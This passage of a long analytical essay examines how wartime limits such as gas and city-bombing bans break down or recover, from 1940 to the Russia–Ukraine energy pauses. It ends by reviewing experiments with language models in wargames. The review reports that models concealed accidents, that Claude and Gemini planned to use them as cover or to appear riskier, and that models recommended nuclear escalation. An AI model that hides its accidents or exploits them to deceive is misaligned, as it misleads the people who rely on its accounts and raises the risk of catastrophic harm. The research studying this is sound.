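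| Britain: gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Germany: gas | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Military culture correctly predicts the outcome in all seven cases, and traditional organisation theory does so in three. Each of the other theories makes a prediction in six cases and is right in two. But Legro chose the cases and decided what each theory predicted, and he already knew the outcomes. Some of his choices are debatable. For example, the table lists friction's prediction for the *Athenia* as no accident, although he writes that friction would make an accident equally likely in all three submarine cases. The submarine cases are also about how accidents happen, and the sinking of the *Oxley* broke no limit. That leaves four cases in which a state had to decide how to respond to an incident.

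Fear of retaliation is a strong rival explanation for those four cases. The British army ignored Japanese gas in 1942 because it thought India was vulnerable to a gas attack. The War Office said nothing about Italy partly because an empty threat might show Germany that Britain feared gas. Halder seems to have worried that publicity about Jasło could start a gas war. Legro replies that culture influenced these calculations, and points out that the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept the evidence against Japan in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. But by then the Allies were winning and had little reason to begin a new kind of warfare.

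Japan and Italy offer a better test, because each faced enemies with and without chemical weapons. Japan used gas extensively in China, which could not reply in kind, but did not wage gas warfare against Britain or the United States, which could. Italy used gas in Ethiopia but not against the British. Neither country's military culture changed from one enemy to the next, so the enemy's ability to retaliate explains the difference better than culture does.

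Fear can also help explain the British response in August 1940. Ministers already expected Germany to attack their cities, so they thought they had little to lose by bombing Berlin. A threat of retaliation restrains only a government that believes the enemy will otherwise hold back.

Doubts about the military value of gas explain less than one might expect. A British review in 1939 predicted that chemical troops would do more in the next war than in the last, and in December, after trials, officials described gas as a potential weapon "of great value". Gas can also slow an advancing army, so it should have become more useful to Germany once its armies were retreating, but the German military still did not use it. In early 1945 it used scarce transport to move its gas stocks so that the enemy would have no pretext for using gas. One historian whom Legro cites suggests that Hitler ordered gas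 attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, their dislike of gas may have mattered, but so may their fear of Allied bombers or of a postwar trial.

Culture is also hard to separate from military judgement. An officer who rejects gas because it slows tanks may have inherited a prejudice or may be right. Legro's strongest evidence for prejudice is that services kept their beliefs when the facts changed. The RAF kept trusting its bombers when they were achieving little, and would not give up any of their bomb loads to try gas.

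Legro's theory therefore best explains how governments interpret incidents. It shows why the Germans demanded so much proof of Soviet gas attacks, and why nobody in London asked whether a dozen bombers might have lost their way. It is less convincing on why a government keeps or abandons a limit, because fear of retaliation and the wider aims of the war also affect that decision.

### Causes, pretexts and ignored breaches

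An apparent breach can cause escalation, serve as a pretext for it, or be ignored. Its size does not determine which. The bombs on London killed four people and led to a raid on Berlin within a day, but there was no response when mustard gas wounded twelve German soldiers.

The same breach can also affect leaders differently. The Berlin raids may have hastened Hitler's decision, while Göring had wanted to attack London for weeks and found the raids convenient. A government can also ignore a breach when it happens and use it as a pretext later. Hitler let the first Ruhr raids pass in May, then on 4 September cited three months of British night bombing to justify an attack he had already approved.

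Historians can look for several signs that a government used a breach as a pretext. It may have planned the attack before the breach, as German planners did with "retaliatory" raids on cities. It may show no interest in whether the breach was deliberate, respond on a far larger scale, or have ignored similar breaches when escalation did not suit it. None of these signs is conclusive. Britain also prepared for a raid on Berlin in advance and made no inquiry before launching it, yet its ministers probably believed that Germany had attacked London on purpose.

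Governments also prepare their justifications in advance, so their own records are an uncertain guide. The British officials who drafted the June 1940 order against indiscriminate night bombing remarked that its requirements "will show up quite well on the record" if the warring states ever had to produce their orders.

The difference between a cause and a pretext matters most to a side that has broken a limit by accident. At Anzio a prompt explanation worked because the German commander did not want a gas war and was willing to believe the explanation. If Germany had admitted on 25 August that its crews had bombed London by mistake, the British Cabinet might have delayed the raid on Berlin. But German bombs had killed more than a thousand civilians in the previous month, so the Cabinet might not have cared. A British apology for bombing Berlin would have been much less likely to save London,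 because Hitler had other reasons to attack the city.

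## How the loss of a limit spreads and how limits are restored

By the end of 1940 Britain and Germany had abandoned their limit on bombing cities. They still refrained from using gas against each other, and they mostly kept the rules on each other's captured soldiers. A breach doesn't always stay within its own subject, however. It can undo other limits in four ways:

- The enemy answers a reprisal with a counter-reprisal.
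- A reply does more harm than the act it answers, and the next reply does more harm again.
- A side that cannot reply in kind breaks a different limit instead.
- A side treats all its limits as one bargain, so a breach of any of them releases it from the rest.

A counter-reprisal usually starts with a disagreement about who broke the law first. Every reprisal breaks a rule, so each exchange gives both sides new breaches to complain about, which may involve rules other than the one they first argued over. In the Lieber Code, as quoted by the Lieber Institute, Lieber warned that ill-judged retaliation takes the two sides "farther and farther from the mitigating rules of regular war".

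In the Iran–Iraq War of 1980–88, Iran replied to attacks on one category of target by attacking another. Iraqi aircraft attacked tankers carrying Iranian oil. Iran could not reply in kind, because the war had closed Iraq's Gulf ports and Iraq exported its oil by pipeline. From May 1984 Iran instead attacked ships trading with Kuwait and Saudi Arabia, which were helping to pay for Iraq's war but were not fighting in it. Replies of this kind are also hard to keep in proportion, because nobody can say how many neutral ships equal one Iranian tanker.

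In February 1945, German leaders came close to treating the breach of one limit as grounds for dropping another. After the bombing of Dresden, Goebbels urged Hitler to renounce the Geneva Convention on prisoners of war, which did not deal with bombing, and to shoot captured airmen. Hitler asked his commanders for advice. Jodl and Dönitz told him that the disadvantages would outweigh the advantages, and he did not renounce the convention.

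### Replies that grow

Replies can grow even when both sides want them to be equal. *Two Eyes for an Eye* (Shergill, Bays and colleagues, 2003) describes an experiment with six pairs of volunteers. Each volunteer rested their left index finger beneath a force sensor attached to a small motor. The motor first pressed one person's finger with 0.25 newtons, about the weight of 25 grams. The two people then took turns pressing on each other's finger for three seconds with their right index finger. The researchers told each person to match the force they had just felt, and neither knew the other's instructions.

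The force rose in every pair. Over eight turns it increased by an average of 3.2 newtons, or 38% per turn, and ended at more than thirteen times the starting force.

To find out why, the researchers tested another twelve people one at a time. The motor pressed on a volunteer's finger with a force between 0.5 and 2.75 newtons, and the volunteer tried to reproduce it. Volunteers consistently pressed too hard when they used their other hand directly, but were much more accurate when they used a joystick to control the motor. Shergill and his colleagues concluded that the brain predicts the sensations a person's own movement will cause and partly cancels them, so a push feels about half as strong to the person making it as the same push would from outside. Two children who each insist that the other hit harder may therefore both be honestly reporting what they felt.

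This mechanism concerns force felt through the fingertips, so it cannot explain what states do, and the 38% figure does not apply to air raids. The experiment does establish that an exchange can escalate when neither side wants it to and both follow an instruction to match. Evidence from states is needed to show whether they have a similar bias. One reason to suspect that they do is that a government knows what its own crews were aiming at but judges the enemy by the damage. But a government can also count bombs and aircraft, and the joystick result suggests that the error shrinks when people apply force indirectly. Many large replies can also be explained without such a bias. In September 1940, for example, Hitler deliberately promised to answer thousands of kilograms of British bombs with hundreds of thousands.

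*Facing the partner influences exchanges in force* (2016), a later experiment, covered stronger forces than Shergill's team had used and found that the growth in force eventually levelled off. This would happen if people exaggerated weak forces but not strong ones. The study also found that most people who faced their partner pressed more gently than those separated from their partner by a curtain.

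Whatever its cause, a small percentage excess compounds quickly if every reply repeats it. If each reply is 20% larger than the act it answers, the tenth reply is 1.2^10, or about 6.2, times as large as the original act.

| Size of each reply compared with the act it answers | Size of the tenth reply compared with the original act |
|---|---|
| 20% smaller | 0.11 times |
| Equal | 1 times |
| 10% larger | 2.6 times |
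| 20% larger | 6.2 times |
| 38% larger | 25 times |

One side can stop this growth alone. If A always replies 20% too strongly and B replies with five-sixths of what it received, the exchange stays level, because 1.2 × 5/6 = 1. If B replies with only two-thirds, each pair of replies shrinks the exchange by a fifth, and after five replies from each side it is about a third of its original size. A deliberately small reply, like the generous strategies for repeated games, may tempt A to commit more breaches, so B has to judge whether A is overreacting or taking advantage.

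### Keeping limits apart

Limits often fail separately. The best-known example is the limit on gas, which survived the Second World War. Iran and Iraq agreed in June 1984 to spare each other's towns, even though Iraq had already used mustard gas against Iranian troops. The agreement did not cover the war at sea. According to a Baghdad newspaper quoted in *Carnage precedes ceasefire*, a press report from that month, Iraq intended to keep blockading Iran's oil terminal on Kharg Island, which it considered a legitimate military target.

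Morrow found little sign in his data that states regularly answer a breach on one subject with a breach on another. He thinks separate rules for separate subjects are useful because they help keep a breach from spreading. If both sides understand that mistreatment of prisoners may be answered only in the treatment of prisoners, the failure of the rule on prisoners need not end restraint on gas or on hospital ships.

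Suppose two enemies observe five limits, each with a 2% chance of failing in any month. If the failure of one doesn't affect the others, each has about a 78% chance of lasting a year, so on average nearly four of the five survive. If the failure of any one ends them all, the chance that all five last the year is 0.98^60, or about 30%.

The threat of losing every protection at once gives an enemy more reason to be careful, so a single bargain may make each failure less likely. In this example, though, that threat would have to cut the monthly risk for each limit from 2% to about 0.4% for linked limits to do as well as separate ones. It also would not prevent accidents and false alarms that careful governments cannot avoid.

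Keeping limits separate puts the weaker side at a disadvantage. Ethiopia could not answer Italian gas with gas, so a rule confining its reply to gas would have left it with no reply. A state in that position has good reason to threaten something else, and the law of reprisal leaves some room for this because it doesn't require a reply in kind. Separate limits work best between enemies that can each hurt the other in every area the limits cover.

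### The shackling of prisoners, 1942 to 1943

In August 1942 a largely Canadian force raided the French port of Dieppe. The Germans captured a copy of the plan, which contained an order to tie prisoners' hands so they could not destroy their papers. Germany threatened to tie the hands of the men it had captured, then dropped the threat when the British War Office said it would cancel any such order.

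On the night of 3 October a small British party landed on Sark, one of the German-occupied Channel Islands. It captured five Germans, tied their hands and killed at least two when they tried to escape. On 8 October Germany shackled nearly 1,400 of the prisoners from Dieppe. Two days later Britain shackled the same number of Germans in response, many of them in Canadian camps. Germany then announced that it would shackle three times as many. German officers held at Bowmanville, Ontario, barricaded themselves in and fought the guards who came to handcuff them.

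Each government judged for itself who had broken the rules. Churchill told the House of Commons that the 1929 Geneva Convention protected prisoners once they were securely in captivity and did not regulate what happened during the fighting. On this view, the raiders on Sark had not broken the convention by tying their prisoners' hands, and Germany had broken it first. But the convention banned all reprisals against prisoners, so the British reply was unlawful even if Churchill was right. Switzerland represented each side's interests in the other's country. Swiss officials and the Red Cross could visit the camps and confirm who was in handcuffs, but they had no authority to rule on what had happened on Sark.

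The quarrel spread to a more serious matter within two weeks. On 18 October Hitler secretly ordered his forces to kill all captured commandos, including men in uniform and men trying to surrender. He justified the order partly by citing the tying and killing of prisoners. It went far beyond any justified reply to the events on Sark, and German forces kept killing captured commandos after the shackling had ended.

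The Canadian government had joined the shackling reluctantly, and London had announced the measure without properly consulting Ottawa. On 12 December, after an appeal from Switzerland, Britain and Canada removed the shackles from their prisoners. Germany did not, because it wanted a promise that British troops would never tie a prisoner's hands, while Britain wanted to keep an exception for the battlefield. Many German guards gradually lost interest, and some prisoners took their handcuffs off as soon as they were alone. Germany formally ended the shackling on 22 November 1943, more than eleven months after Britain and Canada.

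The British and Canadian decision stopped the exchange from growing, though Germany did not promptly reciprocate. Calling off air raids would have been harder. Shackling is visible to neutral inspectors, easy to count and quick to undo, and freeing the German prisoners' hands did not make any British city more vulnerable. The two sides also kept cooperating on other matters. In October 1943, with the shackling still officially in force, they exchanged thousands of sick and badly wounded prisoners.

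Germany's reasons for stopping are less clear. Swiss and Red Cross diplomacy may have persuaded it, or the measure may have become a nuisance. The Allies had also captured more than 100,000 Germans in Tunisia in May 1943, giving Germany much more reason to care how its enemies treated prisoners. The dispute therefore supports the claim that one side can safely stop first when the harm is small and reversible, but it is weak evidence that stopping first persuades an enemy to do the same.

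### The truce on cities in the Iran–Iraq War, 1984 to 1985

Iran and Iraq had far more at stake when they tried to end attacks on each other's towns. In May 1983 Iran asked the UN Secretary-General to send people to inspect the damage, and the United Nations published its report, *Mission to Inspect Civilian Areas in Iran and Iraq* (1983), that June. The attacks continued, and by June 1984 Iranian officials were saying that Iraqi raids had killed 460 civilians in the week since an attack on the north-western town of Baneh, which left 325 dead. Iranian forces were shelling Basra, Iraq's main southern city, and several border towns.

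The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, appealed to both governments to stop. Each undertook to end "deliberate military attacks by any means on purely civilian population centres" from one minute past midnight GMT on 12 June, as he informed the Security Council in the United Nations' *Letter dated 14 June 1984 from the Secretary-General* (1984). The UN then stationed small teams of inspectors in Baghdad and Tehran, ready to examine the site of any alleged attack.

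The terms "deliberate" and "purely civilian" in the undertaking made the inspectors' work difficult. Inspectors could not tell from a crater alone whether an attack was deliberate. Basra lay close to the front and was full of soldiers, so an attacker could always say that it was not purely civilian.

On 21 June, nine days after the truce took effect, the Iraqi foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, accused Iran of breaking it. Al-Qaysi (1984), Iraq's representative at the UN, passed on his letter, in which Aziz pointed out that Iraq had accepted the proposal only on condition that Iran was also committed to it. A week later the Iranian foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, wrote that Iraq had again failed to honour its commitment and had proved "totally untrustworthy". Rajaie Khorassani (1984), the Iranian ambassador, asked the UN to circulate Velayati's letter.

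By the end of June, both governments therefore had a stated reason to consider themselves released from the limit, but neither resumed its general campaign against cities. The limit lasted almost nine months, longer than one might expect from the record of ceasefires. *What Would a Ceasefire in Ukraine Look Like?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research organisation in Washington, reports that most ceasefires suffer minor failures within 10 days and that larger failures tend to come between 65 and 193 days. It adds that outside monitors tend to reduce large-scale violence but not minor clashes. The first accusation fits this pattern well, though these figures are for ceasefires, and Iran and Iraq were still fighting everywhere else.

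The truce collapsed after attacks on targets that it did not clearly cover. On 4 March 1985 Iraqi aircraft bombed a steelworks at Ahvaz and the unfinished nuclear power station at Bushehr. Iraq could argue that neither was a population centre. Iran responded by shelling Basra. Iraq then bombed Iranian cities, and within days Iran was firing missiles at Baghdad. By replying against a different category of target, Iran had extended the fighting from industry to cities. The inspectors could not stop this because the two governments disagreed less about what had been hit than about what they had promised to spare. Attacks on cities stopped and resumed several more times before the general ceasefire of August 1988.

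The inspectors may have helped the truce survive its first weeks by giving each government a way to respond to violations other than retaliating. But there was no similar truce without inspectors to compare it with, and both governments may have had their own reasons to want a pause. Iraq had the stronger air force and a motive to resume bombing cities whenever the war on the ground went badly. Inspectors could have made it harder for Iraq to invent an excuse for doing so, but they could not have removed the motive.

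### Strikes on energy in Russia and Ukraine, 2025 to 2026

Russia defended its strikes on Ukrainian power plants by citing the attack on the Kerch bridge. Russia and Ukraine have since had several pauses in their attacks on each other's energy systems, some agreed and some only announced. None of the pauses has had independent inspectors.

In a call with President Trump on 18 March 2025, Putin agreed to halt attacks on energy infrastructure for thirty days. The Atlantic Council's *Trump's energy sector ceasefire could be good news for Putin's war machine* described this as a calculated concession whose timing seemed to favour Russia. A week after the call, the Kremlin published a list of protected sites, including refineries, pipelines, power stations and dams. It said that either side could consider itself free of its obligations if the other broke them.

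This conditional limit had clearer terms than many of the reservations to the gas ban. It specified the restricted conduct, the event that would release a side and the end date. But Russia counted the thirty days from 18 March, while Ukraine held that the pause began on 25 March, after American talks with both sides in Saudi Arabia. On 21 March a gas metering station burned at Sudzha, in the part of Russia's Kursk region where Ukrainian troops were fighting. Russia said Ukraine had blown it up, and Ukraine said Russia had shelled it. The two governments also disagreed about whether the limit was in force that day.

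Each side accused the other of repeated breaches and took its complaints to the United States, which had brokered the pause but did not publish findings on who was right. On 18 April the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that the month was over and that Putin had issued no new orders. Because the limit expired, Russia could resume attacks on power plants without having to claim that Ukraine's breaches had released it from the limit. For the same reason, this case does not show whether the alleged breaches would eventually have ended the pause.

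A shorter pause followed in the very cold winter of 2026. On 2 February Trump told reporters that Putin had agreed to stop striking Ukrainian energy sites. Hours later Russia caused mass blackouts with its largest missile and drone attack of the year so far, according to *Russia Bombards Ukraine Ahead of Peace Talks, Ending Brief Energy Truce* (2026), a policy brief from FDD, an American research institute.

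Even the quiet days before that attack were weak evidence that Russia was keeping the truce. *'Energy truce' could be preamble to Ukraine peace deal*, from the Peace Research Institute Oslo, noted that Russia normally followed a massive attack with five or six days of lighter drone raids. A pause of about that length could therefore mean either that Russia was keeping its promise or that it was preparing its next attack. Ukraine also had a major blackout during the truce because its damaged grid broke down. Anyone using power cuts to detect breaches would have mistaken this blackout for one.

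Trump made two similar announcements in the autumn of 2026. In September, a day after criticising Ukraine for hitting Russian refineries, he said that Russia and Ukraine had agreed to spare each other's energy facilities (RFE/RL, *Trump Says Russia, Ukraine Agree To Halt Strikes On Energy Targets*). President Zelensky answered that Ukraine would stop such strikes if its partners could secure a "genuine" Russian commitment (Meduza, *Trump claims Moscow and Kyiv agreed to an energy ceasefire*, 2026).

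On 11 October Trump declared an immediate "energy ceasefire". *Russia and Ukraine keep ignoring Donald Trump* (Cook, 2026) reports that neither Russia nor Ukraine confirmed agreeing to it, and that Zelensky called it "news to me". The next day Zelensky said that Ukraine supported the ceasefire but reserved the right to retaliate if Russia did not observe it, and accused Russia of continuing its strikes. *Russia says contacts continue on possible Ukraine energy truce, no progress yet* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that on 13 October Peskov said contacts were continuing without new progress and Russia wanted a lasting peace instead of a temporary truce.

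Ukraine resumed strikes on Russian refineries on 15 October, after several days with none recorded. Its conduct looks like tit-for-tat, but it had another reason to hold back. Cook reports that Trump had pressed Ukraine to spare refineries because American fuel prices were rising before the midterm elections. Russia denies that Ukraine held back. RT's *Песков* (2026), a Russian state media report, says Peskov stated on the day the strikes resumed that there had in effect been no Ukrainian moratorium.

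Both sides soon resumed heavy attacks on each other's energy systems. Ukraine counted 128 Russian attacks on its oil, gas and power sites between 2 and 8 November. On 9 November households in about half of Ukraine's regions had no electricity, and a drone set fire to Russia's second-largest refinery, at Kirishi. Ukraine says the refinery supplies the Russian army, which would make it a lawful target. Under a pause in energy attacks, Ukraine therefore gives up attacks that reduce Russia's fuel supply and export income, while Russia gives up attacks that leave people without heating. The value of each concession changes with oil prices and the weather.

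In September, Atalan (2026) argued in *Is an Energy Truce Viable in the Ukraine War?* that an energy truce could hold only with a narrow register of protected targets, independent verification by satellite and graduated responses to breaches. Each proposal addresses a weakness in the earlier pauses. A register would settle in advance whether a refinery is protected, and graduated responses would keep one strike from ending the truce. Satellites could have shown that the station at Sudzha was burning and perhaps when the fire began, though probably not whose weapon had started it.

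These measures all depend on both governments wanting the limit. On 19 November a coalition of Ukraine's supporters, meeting in Berlin, called on Russia to accept an energy truce for the whole winter, and European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the call on 25 November. Peskov replied that "Russia owes nothing" and described her proposals as ultimatums, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *EU sets two conditions for Russia to demonstrate readiness for peace* (2026). A better way of judging breaches would not have helped at that point, because Russia was refusing the limit itself.

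## How language models respond to apparent breaches in experiments

A large language model is an AI system that learns from a large amount of text and answers in writing. Armed forces have begun to try these models as planners. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) describes Thunderforge, an American project to have language models draft operations plans and orders. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of imaginary countries, and researchers have since run many simulated crises to see how readily the models escalate.

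Few of these tests bear on how a model judges an apparent breach. The closest is *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

### Accidents in simulated nuclear crises

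The two players moved at the same time. In each turn, a player went through these steps:

1. It assessed the situation, including how far it could trust its opponent's declarations.
2. It predicted the opponent's next action and rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high.
3. It declared an intention, which Payne calls a signal, and chose an action, which did not have to match.
4. The program revealed both actions and moved territory towards the side that had escalated more.

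Players chose from 30 actions. Payne gave each a score that the players could not see. Returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions scored 0, announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration scored 125, a tactical nuclear strike scored 450, and a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities scored 1,000. Eight concessions had negative scores.

Any action that scored 125 or more could lead to an accident, in which the program replaced it with an action one to three steps higher. According to the appendices, the probability was 5% if the player had rated the risk of miscalculation as low, 10% if medium and 15% if high. The player responsible learned that this was an accident, but its opponent saw only the result. These accidents added noise to how actions were carried out, always in the direction of escalation.

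Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. There were 46 in all, and 34 of them happened to the side that Payne had made the aggressor. The Allied commander at Anzio had told his German counterpart that an action was unintended. No player in these games ever told its opponent this, although the instructions invited players to consider revealing their accidents.

Some models instead tried to use accidents to their advantage. Claude reasoned that one of its accidents "may actually provide cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini planned to use an accident to appear more willing to take risks than it was. Claude also once raised the concern that an accident had shown the opponent how reluctant it was to escalate on purpose.

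The models mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression. After one of Claude's accidents, GPT-5.2 wrote that its opponent had "a consistent escalation bias". Payne calls this the fundamental attribution error, the habit of explaining other people's behavior by their character and overlooking their circumstances. Jervis noticed a similar habit in governments.

The game may have encouraged the error. Each player saw a record of its opponent's last five signals and actions, and the record marked any large excess as an escalation beyond the signal. The most serious cases also went onto a longer-lasting list of "significant past deceptions". An accident that took an action far past its signal would have appeared on that list beside the real deceptions, so the player would have seen it already labelled as deliberate.

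Accidents were common enough that a player could reasonably suspect one when an opponent's action exceeded its signal. Payne's figures imply that actions exceeded their signals by at least 50 points roughly 105 times. Every accident raised an action by at least 50 points, so if the figures include the effects of accidents, up to about two-fifths of these cases could have been accidental. Players did not know these numbers, but those that had suffered an accident themselves had reason to think their opponents might too.

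The quotations show that players misread some accidents, but not how much the misreading changed what happened next. Comparing opponents' moves after accidents with their moves after deliberate actions of the same size would measure that effect, but Payne does not report such a comparison.

### Escalation without concessions

Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions that had a following turn. The rate was lower for actions that scored 450 or more, but Payne reports it as 18% in the main text and 14% (4 of 28) in an appendix.

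The models sometimes reduced the violence, but they never chose any of the eight concessions. The mildest concession was a symbolic gesture of restraint, and another was to stop fighting and propose a ceasefire. The most accommodating action any model took was to return to its pre-crisis positions, which happened 45 times, or in about 7% of choices.

GPT-5.2 launched an all-out nuclear attack twice, both times by accident. In one game it had chosen a final nuclear warning (scored 950), and in the other a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes (scored 725). Gemini was the only player to choose all-out nuclear war deliberately, and it did so once.

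GPT-5.2 had therefore stopped short of all-out war, but not far enough short to be safe. The final warning was one step below all-out war, so even the smallest accident would trigger it. A player that chose the warning ran a 5% to 15% risk of all-out war in that turn alone. The campaign of tactical strikes was three steps below, so only the largest possible accident would lead to all-out war.

Deadlines had a large effect on GPT-5.2. Against other models, it lost all four games that had no early deadline and won six of the eight that had one. It reached a score of 450 in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. This fits the theory that restraint depends on expecting further rounds, but the games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not explain all the change.

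The results are weak evidence about how a model would treat a limit in a real war. Payne acknowledges that with only 21 games, a few unusual ones could change the percentages. All three models now have more capable successors, which may behave differently.

Payne also designed the games so that the side that escalated more gained territory, and a player that gained enough territory won outright. A player that offered a ceasefire therefore lost territory unless its opponent made a similar offer in the same turn. Deaths did not affect the score. The scenarios added to the pressure to escalate. Players were told in one that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that "all options must be considered". A model that never made a concession may have been responding correctly to these rules.

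GPT-5.2 showed the most restraint in the tournament when it played against itself. Neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons, and the game lasted all 40 turns. But any accident would have pushed one side past that point, so the game cannot have had one, and neither side had to interpret one.

The two sides in Payne's games had also not agreed on any limit, so a player could break its word about its next move but not a shared rule. The simulation therefore tests whether models recognise accidents, but not whether they would treat an accident as releasing them from a limit.

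### Strategies that models write for repeated games

Experiments with the repeated prisoner's dilemma come closer to a conditional limit, because each player's restraint can depend on the other's. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write complete strategies in advance. They collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each combination of model and prompt style, and turned them into code. The strategies then played matches of 1,000 rounds with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of turning into its opposite.

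The researchers used three kinds of prompt. The first described the game directly. The second also had the model criticise its strategy and rewrite it. The third presented the problem as a realistic story, such as a trade negotiation, then asked the model to adapt its answer to the game. The table gives the average points per round when cooperative strategies played each other.

| Model and prompt | Without errors | With 10% errors |
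|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, direct description | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| GPT-4o, self-criticism | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| GPT-4o, story | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, direct description | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, self-criticism | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, story | 2.64 | 2.51 |

Two players that always tried to cooperate would average 2.89 points with this many errors, and two tit-for-tat players would average 2.25. GPT-4o's cooperative strategies therefore coped fairly well with errors. Claude's did worse than tit-for-tat unless the model had first worked through the problem as a story. Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic setting helped the model allow for accidental defections.

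A test without errors would not have shown this difference. When the game was described directly, the two models' cooperative strategies scored almost the same if every move went as intended, but more than half a point apart if some moves did not.

Errors also helped aggressive strategies to spread. The researchers simulated populations of 12 players in which successful types gradually replaced the others. When Claude's self-criticised strategies started in equal numbers, 16% of the populations ended up entirely aggressive without errors, compared with 37% with errors. The researchers think that errors can let aggression pass for an accident, because a player can no longer be sure that a defection was meant to exploit it.

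These strategies had accurate information about each move, but not about what the opponent had intended, so the experiment includes accidents but no false reports.

### Mistaking retaliation for aggression

A model that chooses its moves one at a time has to infer what kind of opponent it faces. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) studied how a small reasoning model did this. The model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, writes out its reasoning before it answers. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against five simple strategies, including tit-for-tat and constant defection. In each round, it saw the results of the previous ten.

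The researchers stopped the model after each sentence of its reasoning and asked it which strategy the opponent was using and whether to cooperate or defect. This let them track how its beliefs changed.

Reasoning helped the model against four of the five opponents but hurt it against tit-for-tat. Before reasoning, the model assigned a 71% probability to cooperating, the best move. By the end of its reasoning, that probability had fallen to 35%. In 95% of the rounds in which it finally misidentified tit-for-tat, the model had earlier identified it correctly, then changed its answer as it reasoned.

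As rounds of mutual defection piled up, the model increasingly mistook a tit-for-tat opponent, which was responding to the model's own defections, for one that would defect whatever the model did. The model's average probability of defecting rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 73% in the last ten. It also expressed less doubt over time, whether or not it was right.

Part of this mistake was hard to avoid, because tit-for-tat and constant defection look identical when the last ten rounds are all mutual defection. The model could tell them apart only by cooperating once and seeing whether the opponent cooperated in the next round. It rarely did this, although it would have been worthwhile against tit-for-tat.

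The payoffs explain why. The instructions gave a 70% chance of another round, so steady cooperation with a tit-for-tat opponent was worth an expected 10 points, and a single defection followed by cooperation was worth 9.9. Once both sides were defecting, returning to cooperation was worth 7 points and continuing to defect only 3.3, so failing to stop lost far more points than the first breach.

The experiment used one fairly small model, and larger ones may do better. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also tested the model against fixed strategies, so no opponent could explain its actions or make a conciliatory gesture. But their method could show whether an AI planner considered the possibility of an accident before concluding that the enemy broke a limit deliberately.

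### Betrayal and apology

In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model would return to restraint after a betrayal. They used a Cournot game, in which firms choose how much to produce and higher total output reduces everyone's profit. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro began by producing 5 units each and earning 25 points each per round. By the fifth round, both had cut production to 3.75 units and were earning about 28 points each.

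In the sixth round the researchers raised one firm's output to 5.625. The model running the other firm raised that firm's output to 5. The researchers then cut the first firm's output to 2.5, which they call an apology, and the model immediately returned its firm's output to 3.75.

A selfish firm would have behaved in much the same way, although the model's behaviour looks like retaliation followed by forgiveness. The most profitable output in that round, against a rival producing 5.625 units, was about 4.7 units, so profit alone would explain three-quarters of the model's increase. The researchers may also have suggested the behaviour. In a prompt for a companion game, they told the model to punish exploitation and to match an opponent that cooperated.

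The apology also reduced the firm's earnings. By producing 2.5 units while the other firm produced 3.75, it earned about 6 points less than if it had returned to the old level. In war, the equivalent would be for a side that had carried out an accidental raid to suspend some lawful attacks for a while to show good faith. The experiment did not include a verbal apology, which would require less sacrifice and be less convincing. The model also saw exactly what its opponent had produced, so nobody could dispute the breach.

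Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, studied a lasting change in conduct by switching the opponent's strategy partway through a repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example from cooperation to defection. In their results table, the best model adjusted in 3.7 rounds on average and people in 5.4. But only ten people took part, and the paper's text conflicts with the table. The introduction describes the models as slower than people. The paper also says that people cooperated more often after the switch, while the table shows a higher rate for the model.

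The study is therefore poor evidence on whether people or models adapt faster. Adapting faster is also not always better. A player that changes its strategy after three or four defections will respond early to a real change of policy, but it will also abandon restraint sooner when a few accidents happen close together.

### Advice on nuclear policy

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, August 2026) tested models as advisers, using 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. The researchers turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and by adding sentences, such as one warning that the country's survival was at risk. Eight models answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers.

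In 76 of the scenarios, the models were asked how far to escalate in a crisis. They recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% to 23% of their answers, depending on the model. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences made three of them choose such options more often.

The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs. If a planner judged apparent breaches this inconsistently, whether a limit survived could depend on which run an officer happened to read. The researchers had set the models to produce fairly varied answers. A military user could choose a more predictable setting, but consistent answers can still be wrong.

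Another 25 scenarios concerned arms control, which is closer to the subject of conditional limits. In these, a model could only recommend that a state cooperate with an agreement or refuse. It could not propose an inspection or a temporary suspension. Jensen and colleagues systematically varied the country and the wording, but not whether the other side had kept the agreement.

In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) looked for simple ways to make models less aggressive. They adapted the wargame that Rivera and colleagues used, in which eight countries, all run by the same model, choose from 27 actions over 14 simulated days. They ran each version ten times with a small model, Mistral-7B. Action scores ranged from −2 for peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack.

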